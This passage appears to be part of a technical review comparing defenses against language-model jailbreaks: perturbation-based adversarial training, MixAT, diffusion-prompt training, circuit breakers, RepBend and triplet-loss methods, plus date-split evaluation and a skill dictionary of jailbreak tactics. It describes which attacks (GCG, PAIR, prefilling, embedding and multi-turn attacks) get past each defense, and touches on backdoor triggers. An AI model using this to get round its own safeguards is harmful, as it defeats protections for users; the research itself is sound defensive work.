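| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Surprisingly, refusal training without any attacks (the middle column) cut GCG's success rate by four fifths, while the similar control for CAT showed no benefit. The two experiments used different models, data and training losses, so it's hard to say why their results differ. For this model, the perturbations seem to matter most against PAIR, where refusal training alone left it more vulnerable than no training did. Sheshadri and colleagues added the embedding and activation perturbations together on Llama 3, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

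The true success rates may be even lower, because the researchers estimated that in some cases the automated judge was wrong about most of the "successes". But they also found some jailbreaks by hand, including one that asked about the subject as a matter of history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion published their past-tense attack in the same month.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a cleaner test of generalization using backdoors, which make a model behave badly whenever a secret trigger appears in the prompt. They tried to remove backdoors from five models without knowing the triggers, so the training could not have covered the dangerous input. On one model, the average safety score on triggered prompts was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after the same training with LAT. The developer still has to know roughly what bad behavior to look for. Casper and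 colleagues also found settings in which LAT without the trigger made a language model more susceptible to it.

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu and co-workers published in 2025, needs no search for a perturbation. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the method ablates particular refusal features in the model's hidden activations. If such a feature is a direction $\hat r$ of length 1, ablating it means replacing an activation $h$ with

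$$h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $\hat r$. The model then has to learn to refuse without that feature. This should help against jailbreaks that work by suppressing the feature. It gives no obvious protection against a prompt that leaves the feature alone and gets around the refusal in some other way.

### Perturbations centered on rephrased prompts

CAT starts every perturbation from a plain harmful request, so its training examples never get far from that request. This would explain why PAIR, which rewrites the request completely, still works so often. The main method in *MIXAT*, called MixAT, moves the starting point. It first rewrites the request with one of PAP's persuasion strategies and then searches for the worst perturbation around the rewritten version. If $\mathcal R(x)$ is the set of rephrasings of $x$, the training attacks come from

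$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

By default, half of the training batches use rephrased requests, half use plain ones, and all receive perturbations. The next table gives the combined ASR in percent over plain requests and six attacks, measured on 40 HarmBench requests. *MIXAT* retrained the CAT and LAT models.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
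|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| CAT | 67.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| LAT | 97.5 | 67.5 | 75 |
| PAP-AT | 77.5 | 70 | 85 |
| MixAT | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 7.5 | 15 | 5 |

For Zephyr, the paper's text gives MixAT's combined ASR as 12.5% rather than 15%, a difference of one request. Three evaluations of the same model gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%, so neither figure is more believable. CAT's results varied much more, at 70%, 40% and 55%, but its lowest ASR was still far above MixAT's highest.

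The LAT row probably understates how well LAT works. Sheshadri and colleagues' published Llama 3 model had a combined ASR of 40%, but retraining with their code gave 67.5%. On Zephyr, stronger LAT settings lowered the combined ASR to 52.5% but also cut accuracy on a set of easy multiple-choice science questions from the original model's 81% to 31.7%.

On Zephyr and Llama 3, MixAT held the success rates of PAP, PAIR and TAP to 2.5% or less. Its main weakness was GCG, whose prompts are much less like the ones MixAT trains on. GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time on Zephyr, 22.5% on Llama 3 and 40% on Mistral 7B, where the combined ASR was 52.5%. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples removed most of this weakness on Zephyr and Llama 3, but it raised the cost of training Zephyr from about $11 to $80, and GCG was no longer a held-out attack.

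On a few attacks outside the main suite, MixAT did no better than the methods it improves on. BEAST, another suffix attack, never succeeded against Zephyr trained with either CAT or MixAT. An attack that uses examples of compliance succeeded 8% of the time against Llama 3 trained with MixAT, but never against the versions trained with CAT or LAT.

*MIXAT* trained and tested most of these models compressed to 4 bits per weight. Without compression, the combined ASR on Zephyr rose from 67.5% to 90% for CAT and from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT.

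### Does it matter where the perturbation starts?

*MIXAT* tests whether MixAT does well simply because it trains on two kinds of attack. It compares MixAT with a variant called DualAT, which trains on unperturbed rephrasings in some batches and on perturbed plain requests in the others, so it never combines the two in one example. DualAT's combined ASR was 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3, compared with 15% and 25% for MixAT.

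Those gaps are only three and five requests. Testing ten different shares of rephrasings on Zephyr makes the comparison more convincing. MixAT's combined ASR stayed between 5% and 22.5%, while DualAT's ranged from 15% to 77.5%. MixAT did better at nine of the ten shares.

The most informative case is when every training prompt is a rephrasing. Without perturbations, DualAT becomes PAP-AT, so the two methods train on the same kind of text and differ only in whether they perturb it.

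| Attack on Zephyr 7B | Rephrasings alone | Rephrasings with perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| PAIR | 15% | 0% |
| GCG | 55% | 2.5% |
| User-written templates | 57.5% | 10% |
| Combined ASR | 77.5% | 12.5% |

An equally short run of CAT, with perturbations but no rephrasings, had a combined ASR of 75%. Either method alone therefore left about three quarters of the requests open to at least one attack, while the two together left an eighth. Adding perturbations also extended the protection to suffixes and templates, which don't resemble persuasive rewrites.

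*MIXAT* suggests that perturbed rephrasings cover more of the space of possible attacks. The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from measuring the similarity between a handful of example prompts, among which the perturbed rephrasing was least like the original request.

### Attacks made before training and during it

All of these methods compute their perturbations against the current model. *MIXAT* tried the simpler approach of preparing every attack once, against the original model, and then fine-tuning on the fixed set. The combined ASR roughly doubled. According to the text, it rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. The results table has slightly different figures, 15% to 25% and 25% to 55%.

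The damage differed between the two models. On Zephyr, rephrasings succeeded more often, with PAIR going from 0% to 20%, while GCG's success rate hardly changed. On Llama 3, nearly every success rate rose, with GCG going from 22.5% to 40% and even plain requests going from 0% to 12.5%.

This likely happened because the perturbations, like any fixed set of attacks, became less effective as the model changed. The rephrasings probably contributed less to the problem, because PAP generates them without searching for weaknesses in the model being trained.

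Even so, the static version did clearly better than CAT, which recomputes its attacks but never rephrases prompts. CAT's combined ASR was 67.5% on Zephyr and 82.5% on Llama 3. In these experiments, the choice of starting prompts mattered more than updating the attacks.

### Starting prompts from a diffusion model

Forty persuasion strategies may still be too few if the starting prompts matter that much. Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training (DAT) takes its prompts from a diffusion language model, which stands in for natural language in their theorem.

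For each of 100 harmful behaviors in HarmBench's training data, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts, ran them on the model they wanted to defend, and kept the 16 that produced the most harmful answers. They then applied CAT's attack to the resulting 1,600 prompts. They removed the practical limit on the perturbation's size, so only the number of attack steps restrained it, and retrained the CAT baseline in the same way.

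The tests used 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The hardest attack, Inpainting, tries up to 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model and succeeds if any of them works. The table gives the ASR in percent on Llama 3 8B. "MixAT-GCG" is the version of MixAT with some GCG suffixes, and "Diffusion only" is DAT without the perturbations.

| Attack | No added defense | CAT | LAT | MixAT-GCG | Diffusion only | DAT |
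|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| PAIR | 30 | 13 | 15 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 1,000 random variations | 99 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88 | 0 |
| Plain request, 1,000 answers | 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Inpainting | 98 | 88 | 94 | 77 | 23 | 32 |
| Combined ASR | 100 | 88 | 94 | 77 | 88 | 36 |

Among the older defenses, MixAT had looked close to a solution, with a combined ASR of 15% on Llama 3 in its GCG version, but a new attack in ordinary language raised that to 77%. Circuit breakers did worse, at 94%. The number of attempts doesn't explain the increase, since trying a thousand random variations or sampling a thousand answers to the plain request almost never worked against CAT, LAT or MixAT-GCG. The new attack's prompts must differ from anything these models had learned to refuse.

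The ablation that trained on diffusion prompts without perturbations had the opposite weakness. It lowered Inpainting's success rate to 23%, lower than with full DAT, but random variations of the request still worked 88% of the time, so the combined ASR was 88%, the same as CAT's. Training needed both prompts and perturbations because they protected against different attacks, as with rephrasings in *MIXAT*.

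Hu and colleagues also varied the number of generated prompts per behavior. Increasing it from one to 16 cut the ASR of Inpainting from 54% to 22%. (The main results give 32% for DAT, apparently with the same 16 prompts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Training on the 16 least effective prompts out of each 1,000 left the ASR at 61%, worse than training on a single effective one. So adding prompts does little for DAT if they wouldn't have worked on the undefended model.

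### The same generator in training and testing

DAT's training prompts and the prompts in its hardest test come from the same sampling method, and LLaDA-8B is the only diffusion model that Hu and colleagues list. The test's requests come from a different collection, but DAT trained on the same attack. For CAT, LAT and MixAT-GCG, Inpainting belongs to a held-out attack family. The comparison between 32% and 77% or more is therefore a bit like comparing R2D2 with other models on GCG, and DAT would be expected to do better.

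Without the Inpainting row, DAT no longer has a clear lead over MixAT-GCG on Llama 3. MixAT-GCG's success rates under the other four attacks add up to 10%, so its combined ASR over them is at most 10%. DAT's is at least 8%, because GCG and PAIR each reach 8% alone. The evidence that DAT is more robust on Llama 3 therefore comes entirely from the Inpainting prompts, which are like those in DAT's training data. The same is true for Qwen2.5-14B, where the combined ASR was 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT-GCG.

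The experiment with more prompts per behavior also measured only Inpainting, so it has the same limitation. Hu and colleagues take it as support for their theorem, but the theorem depends on how closely the generator matches natural language, and drawing more samples doesn't change that. More samples only bring the training data closer to the generator's distribution, which may leave out some natural prompts.

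The paper argues that the generator isn't just another narrow source of attacks. Inpainting prompts that worked on Llama 3 also worked on five other models, including the LAT and circuit-breaker versions of Llama 3, much more often than GCG suffixes or random variations did. The prompts were also more varied. These results suggest that the prompts exploit weaknesses many models share, but a model trained on them may still fail to refuse other natural prompts that the generator rarely or never produces.

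The tests of DAT don't include requests translated into other languages or rewritten in the past tense, which would have been the obvious attacks to try. Testing prompts from a second, unrelated diffusion model would also help show whether models trained with DAT have learned to refuse harmful requests in general or mainly those that read like LLaDA's output.

PAIR is the closest to such a test in the published results, since it writes natural language and played no part in DAT's training. On Llama 3, it succeeded on 8% of requests against DAT and 13% against CAT, a difference of five requests out of 100 that could easily be chance. On Qwen2.5-14B, it succeeded on 0% against DAT and 14% against CAT, which is less likely to be chance. Against MixAT-GCG, which does train on rephrasings, it succeeded on 3% on Llama 3 and 2% on Qwen2.5-14B. So diffusion prompts seem to give some protection against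 a rephrasing attack that wasn't used in DAT's training, at least when PAIR gets only 20 attempts per request, as it did here.

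## Representation rerouting and its tests on fixed attacks

R2D2, CAT, MixAT and DAT all search for prompts or perturbations that lead a model to give harmful answers, so their protection depends on what they find. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid this search. They reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. If training makes those states useless for writing the answer, the form of the prompt should no longer matter. They call this method circuit breaking and its main version representation rerouting.

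Representation rerouting requires a developer to collect examples of harmful answers rather than jailbreaks. This is easier because a developer can list the kinds of answer a model should never give, but not every way of asking for them. The method's weakness is that it assumes harmful content produces much the same internal states under every prompt. It gives no protection if an unusual prompt produces a harmful answer through internal states that training didn't reroute.

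### The two losses

During training, Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and run both models on the same text. Let $h$ be the frozen model's internal state at some layer and $h'$ the state of the model in training. On harmful text, training minimizes the rerouting loss

$$L_s = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two states point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. On harmless text, training minimizes the retain loss, which is the distance between the two states:

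$$L_r = \|h - h'\|_2$$

The two models are identical at the start, so the rerouting loss is 1 and the retain loss is 0. If training lowers the cosine similarity on a piece of harmful text to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, the rerouting loss is 0.8 and training keeps pushing the states apart. If the similarity falls to −0.1, about 96 degrees, the maximum in the formula makes the loss 0. The rerouting loss therefore stops pushing the states apart once they are at right angles.

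Any direction at right angles to the original representation minimizes the loss, whether or not it leads to a refusal. Under attack, the defended model often begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text.

The weights on the two losses change during training. At step $t$ of $T$, they are

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

for the rerouting and retain losses respectively. Zou and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ and $T = 150$ for Llama 3 8B. The rerouting weight starts at 10, falls to 7.5 halfway through and ends at 5, while the retain weight rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Early training concentrates on disrupting harmful states, and later training puts more effort into keeping harmless ones intact. For Mistral 7B they used $\alpha = 5$.

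The rerouting loss was applied at layers 10 and 20. Training left the original weights unchanged and updated only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a set of small matrices added to every linear layer in transformer layers 0 through 20. This took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with 128 GPU-hours for R2D2.

### The training data

For the harmful set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded examples whose wording overlapped heavily with HarmBench's standard requests. The harmless set, or retain set, contains ordinary conversations and the XSTest questions. Because the circuit-breaker model was trained on XSTest, Hu and colleagues warn that the good XSTest score they measured for it can't be compared fairly with other defenses' scores.

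Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues changed this data in two ways. To elicit the internal states that occur when the model doesn't refuse, they removed the user's request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. This change cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing. Without these refusals, the average ASR was even lower, at 0.6%, but the model was less capable.

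The method needs no jailbreak prompts in training, but Zou and colleagues chose its settings, such as $\alpha$, using ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. The attack families in their tests were therefore not entirely absent from the development of the defense, although they were absent from the training data.

### The original results

The table gives the ASR in percent on HarmBench requests. R2D2 is a fine-tune of a different Mistral model, so its column allows only a rough comparison.

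| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| User-written templates | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP prompts made on another model | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
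| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimized input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Vectors added to the activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Rerouting cut the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3. R2D2 did better than rerouting against GCG, the attack it was trained on, and against translation attacks. Rerouting did much better against PAIR and TAP, where R2D2 had always been weak.

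The prefilling result fits the theory behind the method best. The attacker writes the start of the answer, which bypasses the point where the model would either comply or refuse. Ordinary refusal training had little effect after that point, and Llama 3 completed 84.9% of the answers. With circuit breakers it completed 3.3%, because rerouting acts on the states that produce the rest of the answer.

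The averages understate the remaining risk. Zou and colleagues don't report a combined attack success rate, but it must be at least 23.3% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama 3. The Llama 3 minimum falls to 7.5% if the attacker can only send text.

Over-refusal rose a little. On 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral, compared with 10.6% for R2D2.

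Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling internal states. In the same tests, the attack success rate against Cygnet was 7.9% for optimized embeddings and 0.0% for every other attack.

### Images, tool use and new kinds of harm

If rerouting acts on the answer, it should also help against attacks that don't come through text. Zou and colleagues applied it to a model that reads images, adding examples with images to the training data. They then attacked the model with projected gradient descent (PGD), Mądry and colleagues' multi-step image attack, which ran for 1,000 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 32/255. The attack succeeded on 91.0% of 133 harmful requests against the original model and 14.3% against the defended one. Instructing the original model to refuse unsafe questions didn't help, as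 the attack still succeeded on 96.2% of requests.

This result is far better than image classifiers have achieved against smaller perturbations, but the task is different. An attacker needs to change only one label to fool a classifier, whereas getting a harmful answer requires controlling a long series of steps, any of which the defense can interrupt. Zou and colleagues point out that their method would not help a classifier, because no class label is harmful in itself.

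They ran a similar test on a model that can call software functions, such as one that sends an email. When the attacker forced the answer to begin with a function call, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out fell from 82% to 14%. Here too, they had added examples of harmful function calls to the training data.

With rerouting, the training data still has to cover the kinds of harm the developer wants to prevent, rather than the kinds of prompt. Zou and colleagues split their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate Llama 3 model on each one, and tested every model on all six. Each model did well on its own category, but its protection on the others depended largely on how similar they were to the training category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better to other categories than training on cybercrime did.

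They also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a classifier on the same data to recognize harmful states. If the classifier flagged any token of an answer, the system stopped and printed a refusal. Across five attacks on Llama 3, the average ASR was 6.8% with a small neural network as the classifier and 3.1% with rerouting. So recognizing harmful states accounts for much of the benefit, at least when the attacker doesn't know about the classifier, as in these tests.

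### Two independent tests

Later papers attacked the published Llama 3 model with methods not designed to defeat circuit breakers. Hu and colleagues used it as a baseline for DAT. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a different defense, which rewrites a model's replies to mislead an attacker's scoring model. The table gives the ASR in percent from both papers.

| Test | Attack | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
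|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GCG | 39 | 3 |
| | PAIR, 20 attempts | 30 | 9 |
| | Plain request, 1,000 answers | 33 | 13 |
| | 1,000 random variations | 99 | 56 |
| | 1,024 diffusion prompts (Inpainting) | 98 | 92 |
| Gong and colleagues | Crescendo | 61.0 | 18.9 |
| | Chain of Attack | 59.5 | 23.4 |
| | ActorBreaker | 23.9 | 14.9 |
| | Foot-in-the-Door | 32.9 | 15.0 |
| | X-Teaming | 50.6 | 12.9 |

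The five attacks in the lower half are multi-turn and use a judge model's scores to revise prompts that fail. They are a good test of generalization because Zou and colleagues had concentrated on single-turn conversations. The average attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 17.0%. This test was harder than replaying old prompts because the attacks adjusted their prompts to the defended model's replies, but they still weren't adaptive attacks on the defense.

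How can the same model resist most multi-turn attacks and fail against 92% of requests in the other test? One reason is the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues count a request as broken if any of about a thousand attempts works. Suppose that every random variation had the same independent chance $p$ of success. The ASR after 1,000 attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^{1000}$$

An ASR of 99% for the undefended model means that $p$ is about one in 220, and 56% with circuit breakers means that it is about one in 1,200. These figures are rough because real requests differ in difficulty, but they show that a defense can block more than four fifths of the attempts that would have worked and still fail on over half the requests.

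Random variations and repeated plain requests almost never worked against CAT and LAT on the same budget, so the budget only partly explains their success against circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are also weaker against these two attacks in particular.

The same calculation for the diffusion prompts gives a chance of about one in 260 without the defense and one in 400 with it. Rerouting seems to have cut the chance by only about a third, much less than for random variations. These prompts also defeated CAT and LAT, so the weakness is not specific to rerouting. Still, rerouting was based on the idea that the form of the prompt shouldn't matter, and this result is clear evidence against a strong version of that idea.

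Judging errors could have inflated some of the figures for circuit breakers. An automated judge can score plain refusals easily, but answers that begin harmfully and then become incoherent are harder to score, and one mistake in a thousand answers is enough to count the request as broken. Hu and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which is fairly strict about incoherent answers, so judging errors probably don't explain most of the 92%.

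Gong and colleagues report each attack separately. Chain of Attack alone succeeds on 23.4% of requests, so an attacker who could try all five attacks would succeed on at least that many, and probably more. Broken answers may also give the attacker's judge poor information about which prompts are making progress, which would be a second way rerouting helps against this kind of attack. The paper doesn't test this, but its own defense works by misleading the judge, and combining it with rerouting lowered the average success rate to 3.0%.

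### Altered text and lenient judges

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, offer a possible explanation for the weakness to random variations. They took harmful requests and answers from HarmBench, randomly changed the capitalization and translated the text into five languages. They then measured how far each defense moved the model's internal states on the altered text, as a fraction of how far it moved them on the original. They kept the smallest fraction for each request and averaged these over 159 requests.

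A result of 1 would mean that the defense affects every version equally, while a result near 0 would mean that it hardly affects some versions. Circuit breakers scored 0.63 by ordinary distance and 0.49 by cosine distance. So for a typical request, at least one simple alteration cut the effect of rerouting by between a third and a half. The test measures internal states, not successful attacks, and it alters the answers as well as the prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about the random-variation attack.

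Simko and colleagues' tests also show that results for circuit breakers depend heavily on the judge. They optimized input embeddings under six different settings and kept the most harmful answer to each request. The attack success rate against circuit breakers was 90% with the HarmBench judge and 29% with StrongREJECT. The HarmBench judge's verdict tends to depend on the first few words, so it may count an answer as harmful even if the rest is nonsense. Zou and colleagues used this judge too, but checked its verdicts by hand.

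Both figures are well above Zou and colleagues' 9.6% for a similar attack on the same model. Part of the gap comes from keeping only the most successful of six settings, but even the least successful reached 27% under the HarmBench judge. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) had argued that the original paper might overestimate robustness to embedding attacks. Re-tests in which attackers directly target the defense also provide evidence about text prompts.

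### RepBend removes the stopping point

Later defenses keep the general idea and change the loss. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, measure how far each state moves instead of the angle through which it turns. Let $v_s$ be the change in a state on safe text and $v_u$ the change on unsafe text. Their method, RepBend, minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 \;-\; \alpha\|v_u\|_2 \;-\; \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

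The first two terms keep safe states close to their original values and push unsafe states away from theirs. In the third, $\overline{\cos}(A_u)$ is the average cosine similarity between the model's states on different unsafe prompts. Raising it makes the model respond similarly to all of them, ideally with a refusal. Circuit breakers, by contrast, often produce gibberish. The last term keeps the model's predictions on safe text close to the original model's.

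To see the effect of the change of distance, suppose that the original harmful state is the two-dimensional vector $(1, 0)$. Moving it to $(0, 1)$ brings the rerouting loss to zero, while moving it to $(11, 0)$ leaves that loss at its maximum, because the direction is the same. RepBend's second term rewards the move to $(11, 0)$ much more, since the distance is 10 compared with about 1.4, and this reward grows without limit as the distance increases. Simko and colleagues say this makes RepBend hard to train, since the loss can fall toward negative infinity unless the developer stops training in time.

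Yousefpour and colleagues found that the method works best in the middle and later layers, from about layer 20 onward. They report that it reduced attack success rates by up to 95% across several jailbreak benchmarks, with negligible loss of general ability.

Simko and colleagues' tests of the published Llama 3 model don't support the second part of that claim. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 75% for the original model, 75% with circuit breakers and 49% with RepBend. On a test that asks for truthful written answers, RepBend reduced the score from 46% to 2%, although it scored slightly higher than the original on the multiple-choice version. The RepBend model seems to have kept its knowledge but lost much of its ability to write out an answer, which makes the low success rates of attacks against it less impressive.

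### Contrastive training compares distances

Simko and colleagues' own defense uses a triplet loss, which researchers originally developed for recognizing faces. It asks whether a state is closer to one reference point than to another. For a harmful example with old state $h_h$ and new state $h'_h$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(h'_h, \bar h') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance, $\bar h'$ is the average of the new harmful states in the training batch, and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero once the new state is closer to the harmful average than to its own old position by at least $m$.

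With a margin of 0.5, a state at distance 0.3 from the average and 0.6 from its old position has a loss of $0.3 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2$. If it moves to 0.9 from its old position while staying 0.3 from the average, the sum is −0.1 and the loss is 0. The loss then stops pushing the state farther from its old position, whereas RepBend's loss continues to do so.

A second triplet loss keeps each harmless state closer to its old position than to the harmful average. This separates harmless states from harmful ones, which neither circuit breakers nor RepBend does explicitly. In a further variant, a small attack module inserted at a random layer learns to produce harmful answers, and the defense trains on the resulting states. This variant combines rerouting with a search for perturbations, which is close to latent adversarial training.

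The next table gives the ASR on Llama 3 8B in percent. Each cell shows the result under the HarmBench judge, then under StrongREJECT. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger version of GCG published after circuit breakers. It optimizes a suffix for the expected harmfulness of the model's answers rather than for one fixed opening.

| Defense | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Input embeddings, best of six settings |
|---|---|---|---|
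| None | 31.3 / 18.8 | 52.5 / 40.0 | 100 / 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9 / 1.4 | 13.8 / 3.8 | 90.2 / 29.3 |
| RepBend | 2.9 / 0.0 | 11.3 / 6.3 | 73.2 / 39.0 |
| Triplet loss | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 12.2 |
| Triplet loss with attack module | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 2.5 | 75.6 / 4.9 |

RepBend and circuit breakers are about equally robust here. Against REINFORCE-GCG, RepBend did better by two requests out of 80 under one judge and worse by two under the other. The triplet loss did better than both, and the model trained with it kept general ability close to the original model's, with 74% on GSM8K. Under REINFORCE-GCG, the triplet loss beat circuit breakers by three requests with the strict judge and eleven with the lenient one, so most of its gain may come from avoiding answers that start harmfully and then become incoherent.

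These models were trained on some jailbreaks, because Simko and colleagues drew their 10,000 harmful examples from two collections that include natural-language jailbreak prompts. Zou and colleagues used none. A rephrasing attack would therefore be a poor test of generalization for these models, but the prompts have little in common with optimized suffixes or embeddings. The extra data probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a model trained on the same data without the new loss terms performed about as well as circuit breakers.

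The triplet model with the attack module scored 0.80 by ordinary distance and 0.70 by cosine distance on the capitalization and translation measure, compared with 0.63 and 0.49 for circuit breakers. It should resist random variations better, but Simko and colleagues didn't test that attack, diffusion prompts or multi-turn conversations. Their defense was less robust on Mistral 7B than on Llama 3, but it still did better than circuit breakers on Mistral.

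## Studies that train on earlier attacks and test on later ones

Most of the attacks in the experiments so far already existed when researchers designed the defenses. Developers who release a chat model must also defend against attacks that nobody has published yet. Researchers can simulate this by training only on attacks from before a cutoff date and testing on later ones.

### Why the date matters

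The idea of training on earlier attacks and testing on later ones comes from malware detection. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that the near-perfect scores of Android malware classifiers were often inflated, partly because researchers had ignored dates when splitting their data. A classifier could then learn from programs written after the ones it was tested on, which is impossible in real use. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), recommends testing on data newer than the training data in any area of security where attacks keep changing.

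Leaving out a family of jailbreaks without regard to date allows the same mistake. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model against strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten jailbreak papers, including the past-tense paper of 2024. Its held-out attacks included AutoPrompt, which dates from 2020. Resisting AutoPrompt is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has invented yet, even though it belongs to a left-out family. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it uses only published attacks and the developer of a new model may have trained on them.

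A held-out attack family can also be too easy a test. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that rejected 96.58% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. It rejected 96.44% after training on plain harmful requests alone. If a defense can do this well without training on any jailbreaks, the test can't measure how much protection carries over from one jailbreak to another.

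Splitting attacks by date makes a strict test only if some of the later attacks are of a new kind. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) shows this for software that detects network intrusions. When the attack types were familiar, one detector caught all attacks on a random split, and 99.5% when it trained on the earliest 70% of each type and was tested on the latest 30%. When one attack type at a time was left out of training, detection fell to 76.2% on the random split and 69.6% on the date split.

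The test attacks also have to be new to the researchers. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) finalized its defense for image-reading models on May 31, 2026, and added four attacks to its tests on July 16. But all four came from the existing literature, so the split reflects when the attacks were added to the tests, not when they were published.

Even a proper date split leaves out adaptive attacks, because the inventors of the later attacks were trying to break other models and had no chance to adjust to the defense under test. Wang and colleagues' own experiment shows how an attacker might adjust. Their attacker, a language model that learned from its failures, broke a circuit-breaker model on 73% of requests. Role-play and fiction made up about 25% of its successful strategies at first. After the defender trained on the successful attacks, that share fell below 5%, and the attacker relied more on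 neutral technical language and indirect questions. The training still helped the defender, which eventually cut the attacker's success rate to 7%.

### A dictionary of jailbreak skills

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) used a date split to test whether new jailbreaks mostly recombine old tactics. They used language models to extract 16,901 "skills" from the attacks in 32 papers dated November 2022 to November 2024. A skill is one thing a prompt does to get past a refusal, such as presenting the request as academic research. PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, published as separate attacks, both use this skill.

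Dabas and colleagues then compressed the skills into about 397 basic ones, called primitives. Only attacks from before August 15, 2024 went into this dictionary. (Dividing 16,901 by 397 gives about 43 skills per primitive, whereas they report a compression of about 35 times. The figures would agree if about 13,900 of the skills came from before the cutoff.)

The test is whether the dictionary can account for skills found in attacks from after the cutoff. Dictionary learning usually does this by representing each skill as a vector. If $s$ is the vector for a new skill and $d_1, \dots, d_{397}$ are the vectors for the primitives, the standard method looks for weights $w_i$ that minimize

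$$\Big\|s - \sum_{i=1}^{397} w_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{397} |w_i|$$

The first term measures how badly the weighted primitives reproduce the new skill. The second term penalizes the total weight, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so the reconstruction is called sparse. In the simplest case, where the primitives have length 1 and are at right angles, each positive weight is the skill's overlap with that primitive minus $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, overlaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

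Skills from the later attacks needed only about five to seven primitives on average. A language model scored how well the chosen primitives explained each skill. This explainability score rose as the dictionary covered more attacks, then leveled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. Dabas and colleagues take the plateau as their main evidence that new jailbreaks contain less and less that is new.

### Other explanations for the plateau

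Attackers reuse tactics. In a red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51% of the dialogues used impersonation or fictional scenarios. However, an attacker needs only one tactic that works, and the most common tactic in the challenge was not the most successful.

The plateau is harder to interpret because language models both extracted the skills and scored the explanations. If the extracting model described every attack in a few stock phrases, such as "appeal to authority" or "academic framing", new attacks would look familiar even if their prompts were quite different. The score could also level off because the judge rarely gives the highest scores. To help check for both problems, people could label a sample of the later attacks without seeing the dictionary.

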